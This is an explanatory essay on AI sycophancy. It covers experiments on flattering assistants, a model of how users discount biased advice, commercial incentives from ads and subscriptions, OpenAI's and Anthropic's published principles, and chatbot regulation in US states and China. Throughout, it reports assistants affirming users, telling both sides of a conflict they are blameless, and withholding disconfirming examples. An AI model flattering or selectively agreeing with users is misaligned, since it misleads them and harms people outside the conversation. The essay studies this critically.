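A third experiment fits this view less well. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. If the neutral assistant was about as agreeable as ordinary commercial ones, many people would like more agreement than they now get. The section "Do people choose agreement when they can compare?" covers experiments of this kind.

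Even if the market stops at the present level of flattery, that doesn't make the level acceptable. Naveed and Fain gave their assistants 1,591 pairs of stories based on posts to "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Each pair described the same conflict from opposite sides. In about a quarter of the pairs, the baseline assistant told both sides that they were not in the wrong. Users may be content with an assistant like that, but it can't help either person in a conflict find out whether they owe the other an apology.

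A stable level of sycophancy doesn't have to be one that users enjoy, either. Suppose people are more likely to check answers that surprise them than answers that don't. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that if this difference is large enough, a company that wants its assistant to look reliable does best to shift some answers towards what users already believe. Their analysis includes no reward for agreement. If they are right, companies would have a reason to keep their assistants somewhat sycophantic even if agreement didn't raise their ratings.

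### Discounting an assistant's bias

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple model to explain their main result. They suggest that people expect an assistant to side with them, and that they adjust for this.

Suppose two people are guessing what $100 invested in shares will be worth in three years. One expects $130 and the other $110. The assistant estimates $120 but shades its answer by $5 towards whoever is asking, so it tells the optimist $125 and the pessimist $115. If both know about the $5, they correct for it and arrive at $120. If each then settles halfway between $120 and their first guess, they end up at $125 and $115, and the gap between them shrinks from $20 to $10. They would have ended up at the same figures if the assistant had told them both $120.

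Now suppose the assistant shades its answers by $10 and they still correct for only $5. They end up at $127.50 and $112.50, so the gap shrinks only to $15. The same thing happens if the assistant shades its answers by $5 and they don't expect any shading. To push them further apart than they were at the start, it would have to shade its answers by over $10 more than they expect. In general,

change in the gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

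where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to the advice.

According to this model, sycophancy does no harm as long as users judge it correctly. It distorts decisions when an assistant is more sycophantic than people are used to, as the version with the extra instruction presumably was, or when people are naive about it. Conlon and Schwardmann report some evidence for the second possibility. Among people who used AI tools at least weekly, the baseline assistant narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among people who used them less. Regular users may have learned to allow for the bias. But they also found the chats more useful and may have given the advice more weight, which would narrow the gap too. Conlon and Schwardmann built the model to explain results they already had, so those results do not independently test it.

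It is much harder for users to correct for what an assistant leaves out than for a slant in what it tells them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was only that all three numbers are even, but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants told an assistant their guess, and it gave them another sequence that obeyed the rule. When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule. With unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% who found it when the researchers instructed the model to give sequences that confirmed people's guesses.

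Those participants would have gained little by reminding themselves that assistants tend to agree, because they needed an example that the assistant had not given them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's chats, by contrast, 38% of the baseline assistant's points still went against the user's leaning, so people could learn from them. How well users can protect themselves may therefore depend on whether an assistant mentions the other side at all. Someone who missed a friend's wedding can doubt an assistant that says "you had every right to stay away", but that doubt won't tell them how the friend saw it.

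Repeated conversations pose a further problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Knowing the chatbot's strategy makes this reasoner less likely to spiral into a false belief, but the danger remains even if the chatbot states only facts. The researchers mention two real users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

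### From economic games to personal quarrels

Eight of the 30 tasks involve a moral choice, such as whether to give money to a stranger, contribute to the shared fund, move part of a contest winner's prize to the loser, or hide an investment's poor quality from a customer. To compare types of task, Conlon and Schwardmann replaced yes-or-no choices with how sure people were of them, which makes the overall effect smaller. On this measure, the baseline assistant narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in the moral tasks and by 0.16 in the others. The difference between these figures could well be due to chance (p = 0.30), but so could the entire effect in the moral tasks. It is therefore uncertain whether the main result holds for moral decisions. The more sycophantic version widened the gap in the moral tasks by 0.08, which could also be due to chance.

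Its clearest effect on moral choices was on people who were leaning towards the higher option, which in most of these tasks is the more generous or cooperative one. They moved a further 0.14 standard deviations in that direction. An assistant does little harm by encouraging people to be as generous as they already hoped to be. But someone who asks whether it was fair to skip a wedding may be hoping for approval of a less admirable choice.

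None of the tasks involves something participants had done to someone they know. Participants had selected an initial leaning a few minutes earlier, usually about a stranger and a few dollars, and could change their minds without embarrassment. The wedding user has already stayed away, for reasons that go back years. To change their mind, they would have to think worse of themselves and perhaps apologise. Cheng and colleagues found the preference for validation in personal conflicts like this one.

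Conlon and Schwardmann reply that this objection "cuts both ways", since social scientists have studied many of these decisions for decades. They add that the experts knew what the tasks were and still expected assistants to drive people apart, about twice as much in the moral tasks as in the others. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicted that sycophantic advice generally makes people more extreme, but not to someone who worried only about quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann also accept that sycophancy may entrench people more in matters closer to their identity.

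Just over half of the study's participants said they used AI for advice on personal decisions. In that group, even the more sycophantic version narrowed the gap, by 0.11 standard deviations, while it had no clear effect among everyone else. This may mean that people who often ask for personal advice are harder to sway than others. But the study made many comparisons between groups, and some will look meaningful by chance. These participants were also answering questions about lotteries and shared funds rather than personal problems.

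Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that Cheng and colleagues' experiment compared an assistant that sided with people to one that didn't, but had no group that thought about the conflict without an assistant. The experiment therefore can't show whether an ordinary assistant leaves people less willing to make peace than they would have been without one. Someone who goes over a quarrel alone, or tells a loyal friend about it, may also end up surer that they were right.

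## The view that an assistant that disagrees can be sold

A company can make money from disagreement even if most people dislike it. If 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users paid $8 a month for an assistant that challenged them, they would bring in about $1.15 billion a year. Users may prefer agreement on average while a sizeable minority prefers to be challenged, and strict tutors and frank editors make a living from such people.

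Some optimists expect honest assistants to win over even people who never went looking for a critic, because they think candour earns trust and customers stay with an assistant they trust. A niche product would not reach someone like the person in the wedding case, who skipped a friend's wedding and hopes to hear that this was fair. That person is unlikely to buy an assistant known for disagreeing.

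### What each source of income rewards

Suppose this user asks an ordinary assistant, gets the warm reply about how the friend may have felt, and resents it. The cost to the company depends on how it earns money.

ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $2 billion a year before the holidays, according to EconoTimes. That is roughly $2 a year for each weekly user, though the figure must vary a lot between countries, and some users see no ads. A ChatGPT Go subscriber pays $8 a month, or $96 a year. An employer that paid $20 a month for each member of staff would spend $240 a year on each.

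| Who pays | If the user leaves | If the user stays but visits half as often |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | The company loses $2 a year | The company loses $1 a year |
| The user, by subscription | The company loses $96 a year | The company loses nothing |
| The user's employer | The company loses nothing, unless the employer stops paying for that user ($240 a year) | The company loses nothing |

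A company funded by advertising loses a little money whenever a user uses the assistant less. A subscription company still gets paid when a subscriber asks fewer questions, and it even saves on computing. But if the user leaves, it loses nearly fifty times as much as an advertising company. So whether subscriptions make a company more willing to challenge users depends on what resentful users do. The company can afford to challenge them if they stay away for a week and keep paying, but it stands to lose more than an advertising company if they cancel.

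Free users are also worth more than the ad revenue they bring in, because some will subscribe. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a reported 35 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a Plus or Pro subscription in October 2025, or about one in 23. If the same share of today's free users eventually took even the $8 plan, the average free user would be worth about $4 a year in subscriptions, twice the ad revenue. A company that gave up advertising would therefore still have a strong reason to keep its free users happy.

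Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, analyse a similar trade-off mathematically. In their model, a company decides before each answer whether to show a free user an ad. Every answer the user reads without an ad adds to their good experience of the assistant, which makes them more likely to stay and eventually to subscribe. Every answer with an ad makes them more likely to leave, although it also makes a subscription more attractive to those who stay. The company should show an ad only when

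chance that the user reads the answer × revenue from the ad > future income lost by showing it

Competition makes ads less worthwhile because annoyed users can leave for a rival. In the researchers' simulations, companies that showed many ads earned more at first but ended up with fewer users and subscribers, and switching to ad-free answers later did not fully make up for the loss.

The model is about ads rather than agreement, but a moral challenge can be substituted for the ad. If users find a challenge annoying, competition gives companies a reason to challenge them less. Companies then have even less reason to challenge users than to show them ads, since a challenge brings in no immediate revenue. But if users see a challenge as part of a good answer, it makes them more likely to stay, and competition encourages companies to offer it. The optimists need users to see challenges this way,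 and choosing subscriptions over ads doesn't ensure that they will.

Employers come closest to paying for disagreement, because they want correct work. OpenAI's annualized revenue from selling to them doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Since AI companies generally sell the same models to businesses and to the public, training meant to satisfy employers might also help people who ask about a quarrel. But the benefit seems limited, because Anthropic concentrates on businesses and developers, yet Claude is still often sycophantic about relationships.

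### Advertising in ChatGPT and Anthropic's pledge

Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The pre-holiday annualized rate of $2 billion for ads is about 4% of that. The $3 billion rate that OpenAI reported after Cyber Monday would be 6%, but it is calculated as if recent sales will continue all year, which is unlikely after a shopping peak.

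OpenAI has reasons to want more revenue from ads. Its total revenue had hardly changed in two months and was about 20% lower than it had expected. Its ad programme reached 89 countries by October, up from just over 40 at the end of August (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). That month OpenAI also confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on a reply (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

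The common criticism that advertising rewards time spent is only partly true of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that advertisers in most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. A long conversation about an old quarrel therefore earns OpenAI little, and the company has more reason to care about return visits than about the length of any one conversation. Ads shown while a user waits could change this somewhat, because a user who sends more messages gives OpenAI more chances to show one.

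EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT uses one system to choose ads and a separate one to write replies, which fits OpenAI's promise that ads won't influence answers. This separation protects users from answers that favour an advertiser's product, but it does not address the broader worry that a company that sells ads will design its assistant to bring people back.

Anthropic gives that worry as one of its reasons for keeping ads out of Claude. In *Claude is a space to think*, it promises that users will see no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It expects such incentives to grow once revenue targets depend on them. Anthropic says it earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions instead.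 It also says it might revisit the decision, and that it would explain its reasons if it did.

Anthropic is right that ads reward return visits, but so do subscriptions, because users can cancel them. The history also suggests that ads are not the main cause of flattery. OpenAI released HH, the sycophantic update of April 2025, about ten months before it put ads in ChatGPT. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise in sycophancy between 2024 and September 2026, when ChatGPT had carried ads for about seven months, though they didn't test the ChatGPT app itself. Ads are also still new, and at 4% of revenue they may not yet have much influence on how OpenAI trains its models.

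Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned from OpenAI over ads, is mainly worried about what happens later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she accepts advertising in itself but objects that people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and that a company using this material for advertising could manipulate them. She also doubts that OpenAI will keep its promises. Gizmodo similarly points out that OpenAI's statement that it does not optimise ChatGPT for engagement is not binding. The trade publication PPC Land expects OpenAI to face the same eventual pressure as other ad-funded platforms to show more ads and keep people on the product for longer.

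OpenAI could prove these predictions wrong. PPC Land notes that the company already lets free-tier users refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. But if Hitzig is right that people confide in an assistant only when they trust it, OpenAI's ads may help a competitor sell an assistant without them. Anthropic is plainly trying to do this with its essay, which compares Claude to a notebook and a clean chalkboard.

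Anthropic's success shows at least that an AI company can do well without ads. It went public in November 2026, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price, according to Forlini. But Forlini attributes its strength to business customers, and one early tester quoted in the article preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 for coding. Customers like these are paying for skill, so their spending isn't evidence that people will pay for an assistant that tells them they treated a friend badly.

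### What the companies' published principles ask for

A company can also try to build a reputation for honesty by publishing the standards it wants its models to meet. OpenAI has done so in its Model Spec since 2024 and reorganised the document on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

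The new Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. If "those affected" covers people outside the conversation, care gives ChatGPT a reason to bring up the friend who got married.

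The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its help. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think again. For example, the model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already changed their mind, because the decision is theirs.

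The warm reply to the wedding question does roughly what this passage describes. It raises something the user may have overlooked and asks a question, without giving a verdict. But the passage only permits this, since its wording is that a model "can" raise such considerations "when appropriate". Its example is also easy, because most people would be glad to be stopped before sending a bad email. The wedding, however, is over, and the user can only feel guilty or apologise. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

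The revision could also make flattery a little easier. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. That is sensible for the length and layout of an answer, but it would be a problem if a model treated a user's wish to be agreed with as another style preference. Mowshowitz objects to the deletions because they included passages about kindness and loving humanity, which are more than matters of style.

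Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it to guide training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage more use or reliance than is good for people. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they make our lives better. When it disagrees, it should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". By that standard, Claude can be warm but shouldn't affirm the user if it thinks they were wrong. Mowshowitz sees a broader difference between the companies, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic putting more emphasis on character and virtue.

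Both companies have therefore publicly committed to something close to honest disagreement. OpenAI has a commercial reason for doing so. In the October 27, 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its needs. A published standard also makes it easier for critics to embarrass a company that falls short.

It is harder to tell how well the models follow these principles. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI had begun testing how well its models followed the Spec by February 2025, when it published an earlier revision, but it still released HH two months later.

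The best measurements come from sycophancy studies that were not designed to test either document. If Anthropic's automatic grader is accurate, Claude departs from what Anthropic wants in about a quarter of conversations about relationships. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this unflattering figure. For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is Naveed and Fain's finding that GPT-5.4-mini judged both sides of the same conflict not to be at fault in about a quarter of cases. Both figures predate the October 2026 Spec or concern models trained before it, so they can't show whether the revision helped. They suggest that a customer who chose an assistant for its published principles would not reliably get the behavior they describe.

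### Letting users choose candour

After it withdrew HH, OpenAI said it would let people choose from several default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. In November 2025 it added a "candid" personality to the list, which also included warmer options like those people had asked for after GPT-5.

Settings like this make disagreement less risky to sell. OpenAI can offer candour to people who want it without annoying everyone else, and a user who has asked for criticism has less reason to take offence. The settings could also help people who know that they look for comfort when they are upset. They could choose "candid" while calm, so that the assistant is already set to challenge them in their next quarrel.

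People who choose "candid" probably already take criticism well, while everyone else stays with the default or picks something friendlier. Even those who choose it can change the setting when an answer upsets them. Offering candour as an option also doesn't show that it makes money, because OpenAI would have little reason to withdraw a cheap setting that few people used.

A high number of "candid" users would be encouraging, but it would be only weak evidence that moral challenge keeps customers. Someone may want blunt comments on a business plan and then switch to "friendly" before asking about a wedding. To learn more, OpenAI would have to compare renewals among people who kept "candid" on for personal questions with renewals among similar people who didn't. Experiments that let people choose between assistants, covered in "Do people choose agreement when they can compare?", test the question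 more directly than the number of "candid" users does.

Personality settings help with moral questions only if they make the assistant more willing to present the other person's side. An assistant can be candid in manner and still take the user's side, as in "You don't owe anyone an apology. Stop worrying about it." That reply is as blunt as one telling the user to apologize, but it only affirms the user's view. A user who chose "candid" might well trust it more because they asked for honesty.

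### Making a challenge easier to take

If people dislike coldness more than disagreement, a company could keep its assistant warm and make it agree less. In an experiment published in April 2026, Yuan Sun of the University of Florida and Ting Wang of Stony Brook University tested how manner and agreement combine by asking people to discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two chatbots changed their opinions to match the user's, and two kept their original view. One chatbot in each pair complimented the user, and the other was neutral.

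The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports that people grew sceptical of a chatbot that complimented them and also shifted its opinion to match theirs. The conversation felt less genuine and more like flattery. When the chatbot shifted its opinion without giving compliments, people were much less likely to notice the change, and in many cases they thought the chatbot was more authentic because it had adjusted to their view.

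The first result is good news for a company that wants to sell honest disagreement. A friendly assistant may lose credibility if it gives in to the user, so the company has some reason to let it keep disagreeing. The wedding user may believe the warm reply's sympathy partly because the assistant goes on to say something unwelcome.

The second result suggests that a company can deal with complaints about flattery by removing the praise while the assistant keeps agreeing with users. "Given the history between you, staying away was a reasonable decision" contains no compliment and sounds like a considered judgment. Most of the mockery of ChatGPT in April 2025 was about extravagant praise, so a company that responds to public complaints might end up with an assistant that agrees without flattering. Its users could regard it as honest and recommend it for that reason.

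Self-driving cars are a fairly safe subject, and few people feel accused when a chatbot disagrees with them about it. Sun and Wang suggest that future studies use more divisive topics and longer conversations. Compliments are only one kind of warmth. The warm reply about the wedding expresses sympathy for the user's dread without praising them, and an assistant could offer more of that sympathy while agreeing less. The experiment also measured trust and how authentic the chatbot seemed, which may not predict whether anyone would pay for it.

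Sun and Wang recommend that assistants signal when they are adapting to a user and let users set how much they adapt. The signal would make quiet agreement easier to spot. It might also reduce the trust that quiet agreement brings a company, so companies may need persuading to adopt it.

### Selling criticism

People already pay for criticism of their work. Writers hire editors, and a company called CodeRabbit sells automated reviews that point out faults in programmers' code. These customers accept criticism, and even seek it out, because they would otherwise suffer the consequences of their mistakes, such as being woken at night to fix a bug.

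Much of the harm from a moral mistake often falls on someone else. The user who skipped the wedding may eventually lose the friendship, but probably won't trace the loss back to the assistant. So the success of products that criticise code or prose is weak evidence that people would buy criticism of how they treat others.

Many people see a therapist or a priest partly to find out where they have gone wrong, so there is some demand for advisers who disagree. These people make an appointment, often travel to it, and expect some discomfort, so they have half decided to listen by the time they arrive. Someone who types a question into an assistant has made no such commitment and can get a second opinion from another assistant in less than a minute. A company might recreate some of that commitment, for instance by selling a prepaid course of several sessions.

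This view remains a guess. The commercial successes described above come from coding, office work and advertising, and they don't show whether moral challenge in particular attracts customers, keeps them or drives them away. The bungled launch of GPT-5 doesn't settle whether it drives them away, either.

A company might do better to sell an assistant jointly to a couple, or to two friends who have fallen out, because it would risk losing both customers if the assistant always took one person's side. Human mediators are paid this way, which gives them a financial reason to be fair to the person who isn't speaking. The arrangement would suit people who have already agreed to sort out a quarrel. But the user who skipped the wedding would first have to invite the friend to take part, and someone willing to do that has already done the hardest part of making up.

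## The view that the market needs outside rules, and the case for letting users choose

When an assistant tells someone that it was fair to skip a friend's wedding, the friend may never get an apology. The friend did not choose the assistant and cannot rate its answer, and the company loses nothing if the friendship ends. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The usual example is pollution, where a factory and its customers may both be satisfied while people downstream drink dirty water.

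Supporters of outside rules think affirmation can harm people other than the user, such as a friend the user has fallen out with. If so, selling a more candid assistant doesn't solve the problem, because the friend benefits only if the user chooses to buy it. Cheng and colleagues' experiment partly supports this view, since people became less willing to make peace after talking to an assistant that sided with them. But affirmation doesn't always harm outsiders. The friend may have no claim to an apology if they spread a lie that got the user fired. The user also shares the harm if they lose a friendship they would have wanted to keep.

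### Why a company might not challenge users alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market. Each decides whether its assistant will affirm users or challenge them when they ask about a quarrel. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for each company's yearly profit and the harm to people outside the conversation.

| | B affirms | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A affirms | A earns 100, B earns 100, outsiders lose 60 | A earns 115, B earns 80, outsiders lose 42 |
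| A challenges | A earns 80, B earns 115, outsiders lose 42 | A earns 96, B earns 96, outsiders lose 20 |

A earns more by affirming, whatever B does. It earns 100 instead of 80 if B affirms, and 115 instead of 96 if B challenges. B is in the same position, so both affirm. Their combined total, minus the harm to outsiders, is then 140, compared with 172 if both companies challenged their users.

Company A loses 20 if it alone challenges users but only 4 if company B does too, because users who dislike being challenged then have no more agreeable assistant to switch to. This is the main argument for a rule that binds every company. A fine of more than 20 for affirming users would have the same effect, because each company would then earn more by challenging them, whatever the other did.

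With these numbers, the companies would not ask for a rule, because each earns 100 without it and 96 with it. But suppose affirming costs each company 10 in lawsuits and bad publicity. Each then earns 90 when both affirm, which is less than the 96 it would earn if both challenged. Neither would challenge first, though, because a company that challenges alone still earns only 80. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies in one may welcome regulation.

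The argument for outside rules assumes that a company would lose many users if it alone challenged them, which nobody has shown. Naveed and Fain found lower satisfaction with a less agreeable assistant, but they did not test whether anyone would stop using it. If a warm challenge drives away only a few people, a company can absorb the loss without a regulator's help. A rule would also achieve less if users could avoid it by switching to a companion app based abroad or running a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

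### What authorities have done

Authorities have mostly acted on suicide, sexual content and emotional dependence, usually to protect children. Some have also tried to restrict flattery.

US state attorneys general (2025) made the broadest demands in a letter of December 9, 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Forty-two signed the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025). The attorneys general defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and said its forms include fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. They also called it a "dark pattern", a design that impairs people's ability to choose for themselves.

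The attorneys general made 16 demands, several of which concern the commercial incentive directly. They asked companies to keep safety decisions separate from efforts to raise revenue, and to judge leaders and employees by safety results as well as growth. They also asked them to test for sycophancy before each release, train the people who rate answers to recognise it, and recall any product they could not fix. Companies had until January 16, 2026 to commit to the changes.

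In their letter, the attorneys general warned that sycophantic products might already break state laws on defective products and deceptive practices. Their definition is broad enough to cover an assistant that inflames a quarrel between friends. However, their examples are deaths, domestic violence, poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis, and it would be much harder to persuade a court that a company was to blame for a lost friendship. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

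The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The orders did not require the companies to change their products.

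California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (*Companion chatbots*, 2025), has no provision on flattery. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would also have required regular outside audits and made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Lawmakers removed both provisions before the bill passed.

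States returned to the subject in 2026. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes new laws in Oregon and Washington as a "next generation" that also covers how companies design chatbots to keep people engaged. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. These techniques include excessive praise designed to create emotional attachment or prolong use, and outputs designed to isolate the user from family or friends. The law firm Hunton lists excessive praise among the techniques covered by the enacted law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

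New York's law takes effect on the same day. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that the law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors. Levy reports that it bars companion chatbots from flattering children or suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or opinions. The state attorney general can sue developers that break the law, and penalties include damages and shutting the chatbot down. Justine Gluck, who wrote the comparison of state laws, told Levy that several of the categories are broadly worded or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might stop its chatbot from telling a 16-year-old "I think you owe your friend an apology", because that sounds like an opinion.

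California passed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law, which fits the idea that companies may accept a rule if it also binds their competitors. But OpenAI had other reasons to support such a law, including the lawsuits it already faced over teenagers' safety.

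### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules on human-like interactive AI protect adults as well as children. Five agencies published the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their real relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

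Translations differ on whether a provider breaks this rule by doing any one of these three things or only by doing all of them. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), describes a single offence, in which catering to users makes them dependent and harms their relationships. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the three with "or". Under the English version, a provider could break the rule if its chatbot flattered a user into dropping a friend, even if the user was not dependent on the chatbot.

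The rules cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it would apply only to AI companions or to virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes question answering and work assistants unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. The rules therefore probably wouldn't cover a single question about a wedding, but it is harder to tell whether they would cover nightly conversations with the same assistant about the quarrel.

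Other articles relate to the incentive itself and bar providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or induce dependence. Providers also need a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from conversations, which could make it harder to learn from users' reactions to advice about their private lives.

Latham & Watkins put the fines at $1,500 to $15,000 for serious violations or a refusal to correct problems, and at up to $30,000 for harm to someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a large company, so the authorities' power to shut a service down matters much more.

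### Flattery is easier to ban than agreement

Someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a quarrel may not be using a "companion chatbot" in the legal sense. California's definition covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Washington's definition omits the social needs requirement, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that a company could easily fall under the state's law by using a chatbot to build loyalty or engagement. A general assistant that remembers its users might therefore count. But the flattery provisions in Washington and New York protect only minors, and no American law described here would stop an assistant from telling an adult that skipping the wedding was fair.

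A ban on flattery would give even minors limited protection, because an assistant can agree with users without praising them. A company that complied with New York's law by removing compliments could still have an assistant that agrees just as much. If Sun and Wang's results apply, that tendency to agree would also be harder to detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic go further and instruct their models, in published principles, not to be sycophantic with anyone. But both companies can revise those principles whenever they like, and the friend has no way to enforce them.

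### Audits, published scores and public assistants

A government could make companies reveal how an assistant behaves instead of dictating what it may tell people. The state attorneys general want independent auditors to examine models and regulators to be able to review the audits. They also want companies to publish sycophancy test results before each release, and to let outside researchers test unreleased models and publish their findings without the company's approval. California has begun to require audits, but only of whether companies comply with rules on children's safety.

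An audit might have helped in April 2025, since an auditor who asked for HH's sycophancy results would have learned that OpenAI had none. Georgetown Law lists questions that were still unanswered three months later, including which benchmarks OpenAI uses, how the update performed on them, and what result would have stopped the release. It also notes that public sycophancy benchmarks exist, so a company could report its scores without creating its own test.

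Because rankings vary so much from test to test, a company that could choose its own test would probably pick one that made it look good. Regulators would have to require every company to use the same one. For moral advice, they could use paired accounts of the same conflict, like Naveed and Fain's. A model's score would be the percentage of pairs in which it tells both people that they are not at fault. Auditors could calculate this without deciding who was right.

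A model could get a perfect score by blaming everyone, or by refusing to give an opinion. So auditors would need to include some cases where one person was clearly wronged, and check that the model doesn't blame the victim. They would have to make moral judgments to choose those cases, but could keep to judgments that almost nobody disputes, such as that a partner's violence is wrong.

A government could also fund an assistant, as many governments fund public broadcasters. An assistant without ads or subscriptions would lose no revenue when an annoyed user left. But its managers would still have to justify their budget, and user numbers would be an obvious way to do it. Many people might also be reluctant to tell a government service about their affairs and family quarrels. Those who wanted agreement could keep using a commercial assistant, so the public one would mostly reach people already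 open to a challenge.

### The case for letting users choose

Adults choose whom to confide in. After a bad week, someone may call the friend who always takes their side instead of the one who asks awkward questions, and few people think the law should stop them. People also choose sympathetic novels, indulgent priests and flattering horoscopes. Opponents of regulation ask why assistants should have to challenge people when friends, novelists, priests and astrologers don't.

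Some users say that an agreeable assistant has helped them through serious trouble. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Users said that validation had helped them recognise abuse, manage mental health crises and criticise themselves less. Some credited it with saving their lives.

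Several users disputed that "sycophancy" was the right word. One compared ChatGPT's manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. Another, a self-described mental health practitioner, distinguished empty praise from telling someone that it took courage to ask for help. Users also argued over an article about a woman going through a divorce, who had found ChatGPT helpful although it never challenged her. One defended her, pointing out that outsiders didn't know what she had been through or what she had told the chatbot.

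That defence exposes a weakness in any requirement that assistants challenge users. Someone who has left a violent partner and asks "Was I wrong to go?" may already have heard the partner's side for years. An assistant that had to present it again could do serious harm. The assistant often can't tell this case from an ordinary quarrel, because it has only a few sentences from one person.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while 9.46% expressed serious concern about it. These figures do not show that users are evenly divided. The researchers matched words against lists, including one that classifies words by emotion, a method that easily misses sarcasm. Their search terms also included general words like "friendliness", "empathy", "conversation" and "letter", so some of the positive posts may have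 been about an assistant's warmth. The posts come from the months when users were protesting the loss of GPT-4o, and people who post about ChatGPT are unlikely to be typical of those who use it.

The quotations are more useful than the percentages because they show that some people knowingly value an agreeable assistant. Other quotations describe harm. One user described people drifting away from friends trying to help them, while ChatGPT keeps telling them they are right. Another abandoned a project after realising their confidence in it had come from flattery. About 1.4% of the discussions raised concerns about addiction.

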